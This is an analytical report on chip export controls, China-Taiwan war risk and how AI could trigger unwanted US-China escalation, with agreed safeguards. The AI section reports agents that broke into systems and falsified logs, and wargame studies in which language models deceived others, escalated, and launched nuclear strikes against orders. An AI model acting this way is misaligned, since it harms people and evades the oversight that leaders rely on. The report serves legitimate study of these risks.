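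Japan will add little advanced chipmaking capacity before 2029. The first phase of TSMC's second Kumamoto factory will equal about 2 per cent of Taiwan's current advanced output (Newtalk, 2026, *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格*). Taiwan's government approved a larger capacity in March, 15,000 wafers a month (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*), and TSMC may still reach it if Japan pays more of the cost. Rapidus, a start-up backed by the Japanese state, reportedly has trouble making working memory cells with its new process (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It has also delayed mass production of its AI chips, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Faisal (2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*).

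### The factories as a deterrent

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is often called the "silicon shield". The United States has a strong economic reason to defend the island because it makes America's best chips, and China has a reason not to attack because it buys chips from Taiwan too. TSMC still makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

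Taiwan has long used its technology to win support abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). But Washington wants to depend on the island less. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a trade show in Taipei that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). Each new TSMC factory in Arizona slightly reduces the American stake in Taiwan's defence, but the Arizona factories account for a tenth of the company's output, so that stake remains very large.

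Taiwan's chip factories should do more to deter an invasion than a blockade. An invasion could put the factories out of action for years. Beijing could lift a blockade within days, and might let chips through to Chinese customers in the meantime.

### The factories as a temptation

China could gain from stopping Taiwan's chip factories if the United States lost more from the stoppage than China did. This argument became stronger on 19 November, when new American rules took effect. TSMC told Chinese chip designers that it would halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained American licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC had announced a similar cut-off for Chinese AI chips at 7 nanometres in November 2024, as Asia Financial's *TSMC to Cut Off All Chinese AI Clients From Its Advanced Chips* reported, but some designers apparently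 kept their access until this year. The new cut-off is still partial, because US officials will probably license phone chips.

A blockade of Taiwan could greatly reduce the US lead in chip production. Nvidia's yearly output has about 25 times the computing power of Huawei's, and if a blockade left Nvidia with a tenth of its production, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 to 1. But American companies would keep the chips they already own, so the balance of total computing power would change much more slowly. Chinese production would also fall if the United States and its allies responded by cutting off spare parts and chemicals for Chinese chip factories.

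If China wanted to stop Taiwan's chip factories, a blockade would suit it better than an invasion. The factories need a steady power supply, and in 2025 the island stored only about 11 days' worth of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity. China could therefore shut them down without landing troops or destroying anything it might want later. But the shutdown would also give Washington a strong reason to break the blockade by force.

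New factories abroad will reduce what Beijing could gain by denying chips to America. If that were its main aim, it would do better to act before those factories open, which is the usual logic of preventive war. But the PLA would have to be ready in time, and no public evidence suggests that Beijing is timing its plans around the construction of chip factories in Phoenix.

### Why China couldn't capture them intact

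Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. Dust, vibration or a power cut can spoil wafers that have been in production for months, and the most advanced lithography machines depend on ASML for parts and maintenance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable those machines remotely. TSMC also relies on foreign chemicals, American software and thousands of experienced engineers, many of whom might flee or refuse to work.

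In *Broken Nest* (2021), the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris went further and proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. The threat would make the island less attractive to invade, because China couldn't count on getting a working supply of advanced chips, though its army might still capture some useful machines and engineers. It would not deter a Chinese leader who wanted to deny the chips to the United States, since destroying the factories would achieve that.

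### What China would lose

The controls reduce what Beijing would lose in a war, because they already block trade that a war would end. How much this matters depends on the size of its other losses. In its 2025 report, the USCC warned that a Taiwan war could cost up to 10 per cent of world output, according to Fox News. By comparison, world output fell by about 1 per cent in 2009, after the financial crisis.

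In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics reached the same global figure, about $10 trillion, and divided the losses by country. It estimated that China would lose 16.7 per cent of its output in the first year of a war and the United States 6.7 per cent. In a blockade without a war, China would lose 8.9 per cent and the United States 3.3 per cent. These are rough estimates from one economic model, made before the latest controls. Even if the controls have since cut China's loss in a war by a quarter, China would still lose about 12.5 per cent of its output.

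If China has less to lose economically, both an invasion and a blockade become easier to contemplate, but the change probably matters more for a blockade. A blockade has smaller expected losses to begin with, and the government can hope to stop before they become unbearable. An invasion also puts the army, the leadership's survival and possibly Chinese cities at risk, so chip sales would hardly affect the decision to invade.

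### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals say it does, because war would end a profitable exchange. Realists say dependence makes a country vulnerable and may push it to seize what it needs. The political scientist Dale Copeland combined the two views in a 1996 article and later in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that current trade is a poor guide to the risk of war, because a dependent country will tend to keep the peace if its leaders expect trade to continue and becomes more likely to fight if they expect to lose it.

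His idea can be written as a simple sum. Let *p* be the chance that trade continues, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the cost of adjusting if it stops:

Expected value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose that leaders would gain 10 if trade continued (B) and lose 6 if it were cut off (C). If they put the chance of continued trade at 90 per cent, its expected value is 8.4. At 30 per cent it is −1.2, even though they may be trading as much as ever. If they expected a war's gains and losses to cancel out, they would prefer war once the chance of continued trade fell below 37.5 per cent.

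On this theory, a chip control raises the risk of war most when it convinces Beijing that more controls are coming. The November rule gives Beijing reason to expect more. But the United States has also reversed its policy several times, as with the H20 and H200, so Chinese leaders still have reason to hope they can bargain for better terms. One weakness of the theory is that governments often restrict trade because they already expect a conflict, in which case the underlying quarrel may cause both the restrictions and the war.

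### The 1941 comparison

Copeland's best-known case is Japan, which had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and within weeks the freeze had become a complete oil embargo, which Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined. Japan had enough oil for about two years at most. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to stop the American fleet from interfering.

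China's position is similar in several ways. Both countries depended on a rival and its allies for something they thought essential to future power, and both saw the restrictions as an attempt to hold them down. China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is also running out.

The chip controls are a less urgent threat to China than the 1941 oil embargo was to Japan, because a navy burns oil every day while a chip works for years. Most of the PLA's weapons use older chips that Chinese factories can make, so the controls slow the PLA's improvement but don't stop its forces from operating. Washington also demanded that Japan withdraw its troops from China, but it has attached no comparable demand to the chip controls. Beijing has even discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, which suggests it isn't desperate for supplies.

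The biggest difference from 1941 is that China couldn't repair TSMC's factories the way Japan repaired the oilfields it captured in the Dutch East Indies. Allied forces sabotaged those fields before retreating, but by 1943 Japan had restored production to roughly three-quarters of the 1940 level. Nuclear weapons also make attacking American forces far more dangerous than it was in 1941. The comparison supports the general warning that being cut off from supplies can make war look better than waiting, but it is weak evidence that the chip controls will do so.

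### China's answer on minerals

China can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports instead of fighting, an option Japan lacked. It refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into the strong magnets used in guided missiles and drones. China also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

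In December 2024 Beijing retaliated against new American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium is used in radio and power electronics, and germanium in infrared optics and some chips (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025). The ban caused American shortages and led some companies to route shipments through third countries, according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Beijing added controls on rare earths in 2025.

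| Chinese restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users, December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters need licences |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

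The military ban bears most directly on a war, and it has survived every round of the truce, as even the official Chinese account in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. It could slow the replacement of American missiles in a long war, though it doesn't affect those already built. Outsiders can't tell how much damage it does, because the Pentagon doesn't publish its stocks in detail and some metal gets through indirectly. New suppliers will take years to start producing, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025). In June 2026 Beijing also restricted exports to ten American organisations, including two companies trying to build a rare-earth supply outside China (Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*).

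China's leverage over rare earths probably lowers the risk of war for now. NDTV reported that Beijing used rare earths to make Trump retreat from very high tariffs. A government that can win concessions through trade has less need to blockade Taiwan. The risk would grow if China lost that leverage while the chip controls remained.

### The truce after the November summit

The truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 now runs to 10 January 2027. They spoke warmly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle the chip dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China had threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule, but on 24 November it instead extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports by two months, to roughly the end of the truce, according to Voice of America's *China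 extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The next day Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. It could double to 40 per cent if US officials decide China isn't cooperating, according to AP's *China and other US trading partners hit back at Trump's new tariff* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reported that Beijing reserved the right to respond but welcomed an exemption for goods covered by an earlier tariff deal. American officials complain that China hasn't kept its promises on minerals and farm purchases. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14–15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. In Copeland's terms, short extensions let both sides keep hoping for trade but give neither much reason to rely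 on it.

### Chips against politics

China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958 came before Taiwan had a chip industry, and the crisis of 1995–96 followed a US visit by Taiwan's president. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force under any of three conditions, none of which mentions semiconductors: Taiwan secedes, a major event would lead to secession, or the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted.

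Xi and Trump also treated Taiwan as a separate subject in Shenzhen. Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" about the island, and Trump said Washington does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times. American officials have used that phrase for decades, so it was less of a concession than it may sound. A move towards formal independence, or a loss of hope in Beijing that Taiwan will ever accept unification, would be far more likely to cause a war than another chip rule.

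Nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of such a war. In an Atlantic Council survey published in early 2025, 65 per cent of several hundred strategists agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who agreed, not their estimate of the risk. No estimate isolates the effect of the chips, but even a small effect would matter. If the risk of war were 2 per cent a year and the chip controls raised it to 2.2 per cent, the risk over ten years would rise from about 18 to 20 per cent. For a war costing $10 trillion, that increase would carry an expected cost of more than $150 billion, not counting deaths.

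## How could AI start a war that neither side wants, and what guards against it?

AI could help start an unwanted war by making a small clash escalate faster than leaders can follow, or by misleading them about what the other side is doing. The United States and China have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and they plan to warn each other about AI accidents. These promises are sensible, but neither government can check whether the other keeps them, and most of the practical arrangements are only beginning.

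A war that neither side wants could start if each side takes steps that it considers defensive but the other considers threatening. Unlike a preventive attack, this doesn't require any leader to decide that war is worth the losses.

### Less time to decide

A Chinese ballistic missile can reach Okinawa in less than ten minutes. A system like Maven could shorten the time a force needs to find a target and prepare a strike, though not the missile's flight time. If Chinese commanders believed that American software could locate their mobile launchers within minutes, they would have a reason to fire their missiles before losing the launchers. American commanders would know this and might want to hit the launchers sooner.

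Some of those launchers carry the DF-26, which can reach Guam with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The United States might strike them only to protect Guam, but Beijing could see this as an attack on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

### Automated responses

Suppose each side's defences respond to every hostile move with one that is 20 per cent stronger. After ten moves the fighting is about six times as intense (1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6.2). If each response is 20 per cent weaker instead, the fighting fades to about a tenth of its first level. Leaders would have ten days to notice whether the fighting is growing or fading if people make the decisions and each move takes a day, but at most ten minutes if machines respond within a minute.

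CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews fears of a "flash war", a military equivalent of the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That day, automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after one exchange's software paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, but no equivalent body has the authority to stop both sides in a war at once.

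Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Jackson is writing about AI in the economy and society, but a network of sensors, drones and missile batteries also fits the description. But warships have carried automatic missile defences for decades without starting a war. Those weapons mostly shoot at things flying towards the ship, so the risk should be much greater if armed forces let software choose targets on the other side's territory.

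### Wrong warnings

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The sensors had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

How far an officer should believe a warning depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then:

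Chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

As an invented example, suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every thousand days without an attack.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms on days without an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis, system works as usual | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
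| Crisis, with jamming and unusual troop movements | 1 in 100 | 2% | 33% |

The last case is the most dangerous. Officers have good reason to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but the crisis may also make the system much less accurate. An AI system trained on years of peacetime data would be especially likely to lose accuracy, and exhausted staff may not question its alarms.

People sometimes trust machines too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, while those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it. These results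 support training, although the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, not officers in a command post.

### Drones and the threshold for a clash

Governments send drones where they would hesitate to send a pilot, so drones probably lead to more encounters. But they may also make each encounter less dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with a crew.

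Near Taiwan, the two sides might disagree about how serious it is to shoot down a drone. In 2013, when Japan was considering shooting down foreign drones in its airspace, China's defence ministry said that shooting down a Chinese one would be an act of war. Drones are also harder to deal with in large numbers. A single surveillance drone is a nuisance, but a ship's captain who sees two hundred drones approaching can't wait to find out whether they carry cameras or explosives.

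### Cyber attacks with no clear author or purpose

In 2026 AI agents broke into real systems without permission, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, and some falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the agents had broken into a rival state's systems, that state would probably have taken it for an attack.

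Suppose hundreds of agents running on American computers had entered a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would have seen a skilled, coordinated intrusion and attempts to hide it. They might also have found that the company behind the agents worked with the Pentagon. Washington would have called the intrusion an accident, but it would have said the same about a deliberate attack. An agent built on a Chinese open-weight model would instead be hard to attribute to anyone, because anyone in the world could be running it.

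Mistakes of this kind predate modern AI. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers turned out to be two California teenagers and a young Israeli who had helped them. The investigation took weeks, but leaders might have only hours if the target were a power grid or a missile warning network.

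Knowing who was behind a cyber intrusion would not always reveal its purpose. A spy studying a power company's network has much the same access as a saboteur who plans to shut it down. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing is also concerned about AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and warns that instability in one country can spread quickly to others. This is one of the few parts of the military AI problem that experts in both countries describe similarly.

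### How language models behave in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each game, eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. The games began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack, and the agents chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to war. The researchers ran ten games from each starting point with each of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

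*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models escalated at first, and that the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they did so. The models also tended to build up arms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that violent and nuclear actions were rare, but that most of the models took some. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that companies normally give a model before release.

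In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and then had OpenAI's models play the same crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the result as models being significantly more aggressive than people. But Lamparth and colleagues found considerable agreement between the two overall, with large differences over particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for real people with different characters.

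Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Some deceived others or took catastrophic actions without instruction, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*. Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. More hopefully, *Managing Escalation* found that two simple, non-technical changes to Rivera's game greatly reduced escalation. How people set up and question a model may therefore matter as much as which model they use.

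#### Nuclear crises with newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, and then chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

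| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also built in accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Opponents couldn't tell them from deliberate moves, and some models tried to profit from their own accidents by appearing reckless. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

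No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

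These results don't show that AI is more warlike than people, because no people played Payne's game. The design also encouraged fighting. Every game had a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. A model has no city to lose and may treat the game as a strategy puzzle. Each model appeared only 14 times, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents just two games. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which reports another set of experiments, does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states, and notes that earlier studies found large differences between models.

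Payne also says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more likely danger is that a tired officer asks a model for options and gets a list with no concessions. The games are useful evidence of that risk, but they can't show how likely a real war is.

The Heritage Foundation ran an exercise called Azure Dragon about a war over Taiwan, then trained a single language model on the results and used it to simulate more wars. In the simulations, conventional fighting could lead to a limited nuclear war, but this did not automatically become all-out nuclear war. The simulations agreed with the exercise, but they don't independently confirm it because the model was trained on its results.

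### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If staff needed ten minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to assess the warning and software helped them do it in two, the president would have eight more minutes to think. That gain would disappear if the armed forces used the saved time to respond sooner.

Better warning would help too. In the peacetime example above, an alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real. If a second system of the same quality also raised the alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the chance would rise to 99 per cent. More often, the second system would stay silent and show that the first was wrong. AI can monitor many more sensors than people can, which makes such checks easier. But if one program combines the data from all the sensors, its mistakes could distort the whole picture. Its developers also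 have no data from a real nuclear attack to test it on.

AI can suggest ways out of a crisis that people have missed. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame about Taiwan in which an AI system played a team of presidential advisers. The human players would have adopted some of its proposals if they had thought of them. The system also ignored specific questions and only partly answered others, so its users had to keep checking it.

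The benefits are most convincing when people have time to check the software's conclusions, as when it studies satellite pictures for weeks to tell an exercise from an invasion, and weakest when it can fire a weapon or start a cyber attack before anyone has checked. Whether AI makes an unwanted war more or less likely therefore depends largely on what armed forces use it for, and neither country publishes enough about that for outsiders to know.

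### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

#### Nuclear decisions

The first formal US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

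Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless reached an understanding in Peru that November. The newspaper describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but in the White House's narrower wording, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That leaves both countries free to use AI in attack-warning systems, where a mistake could mislead the person making that decision.

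Both sides probably gave up little by making the statement, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But officials in both countries can cite it if anyone later proposes doing so.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. All three governments published similar texts (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). They set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had issued the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

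#### The AI incident channel

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official accounts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out.

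Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, it was still unclear how the channel would work.

Before the two countries could warn each other about AI incidents, both governments would need to make AI companies report serious ones, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. They would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected warnings to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts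 down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more warnings, which could build a habit of communicating but would also reveal more about each side's AI.

The channel would be most useful in the hypothetical break-in described above. A call within an hour, with technical details that Chinese investigators could check against their own logs, would be much more believable than a denial after Beijing had complained. But the American government can make that call only if it knows about the break-in, and the company responsible may not have noticed it yet.

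#### The military memorandum

At the September summit the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two sides were still negotiating in mid-November, and disagreements inside the American administration had slowed the talks, according to the Russian magazine Profil (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

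The two militaries already have channels for talking to each other, but these have often failed when most needed. Beijing suspended military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, but used the communication line little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

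A signed agreement would not guarantee safe behaviour either. In 2014 the two countries signed a memorandum on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Beijing replied that American aircraft were spying near its coast. Both governments knew the rules, but China used dangerous flying to put pressure on the United States. A hotline can't prevent risks that one side takes on purpose.

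#### People in military decisions

The most recent understanding is also the least publicly documented. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua reported only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff (2026). The Global Times account doesn't mention military decisions either.

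The two versions don't contradict each other, since military AI is a kind of AI. But Beijing could later say it never accepted Bessent's more specific version. He also didn't define the important terms. A drone shooting at another drone is probably not a "major" action, although a war could begin that way.

Human involvement can also mean very little. If one officer had worked for 24 hours without a break to approve all 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. A useful agreement would have to require that a person be present and specify what they must know and how much time they must have.

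| Safeguard | Signed? | Working in late 2026? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | No, a statement by both leaders | Nobody outside can tell | Hardly |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Announced in official statements | Not visibly by 19 November | Partly, by comparing warnings with known incidents |
| Military crisis memorandum, September 2026 | Not by mid-November | The working group has met | Yes, by testing whether someone answers |
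| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | No, and only the US account mentions military decisions | Nobody outside can tell | Hardly |

Promises about AI are harder to verify than promises about missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer read the evidence before approving an attack, and engineers can replace the software the day after an inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model would choose catastrophic escalation in military use, so even a government that opened its systems to inspectors couldn't prove they were safe.

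Communication lines are much easier to check. American and Soviet operators tested the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour by sending each other harmless messages. The American and Chinese militaries could do the same without revealing secrets, and each would soon learn whether the other answers when relations are bad.
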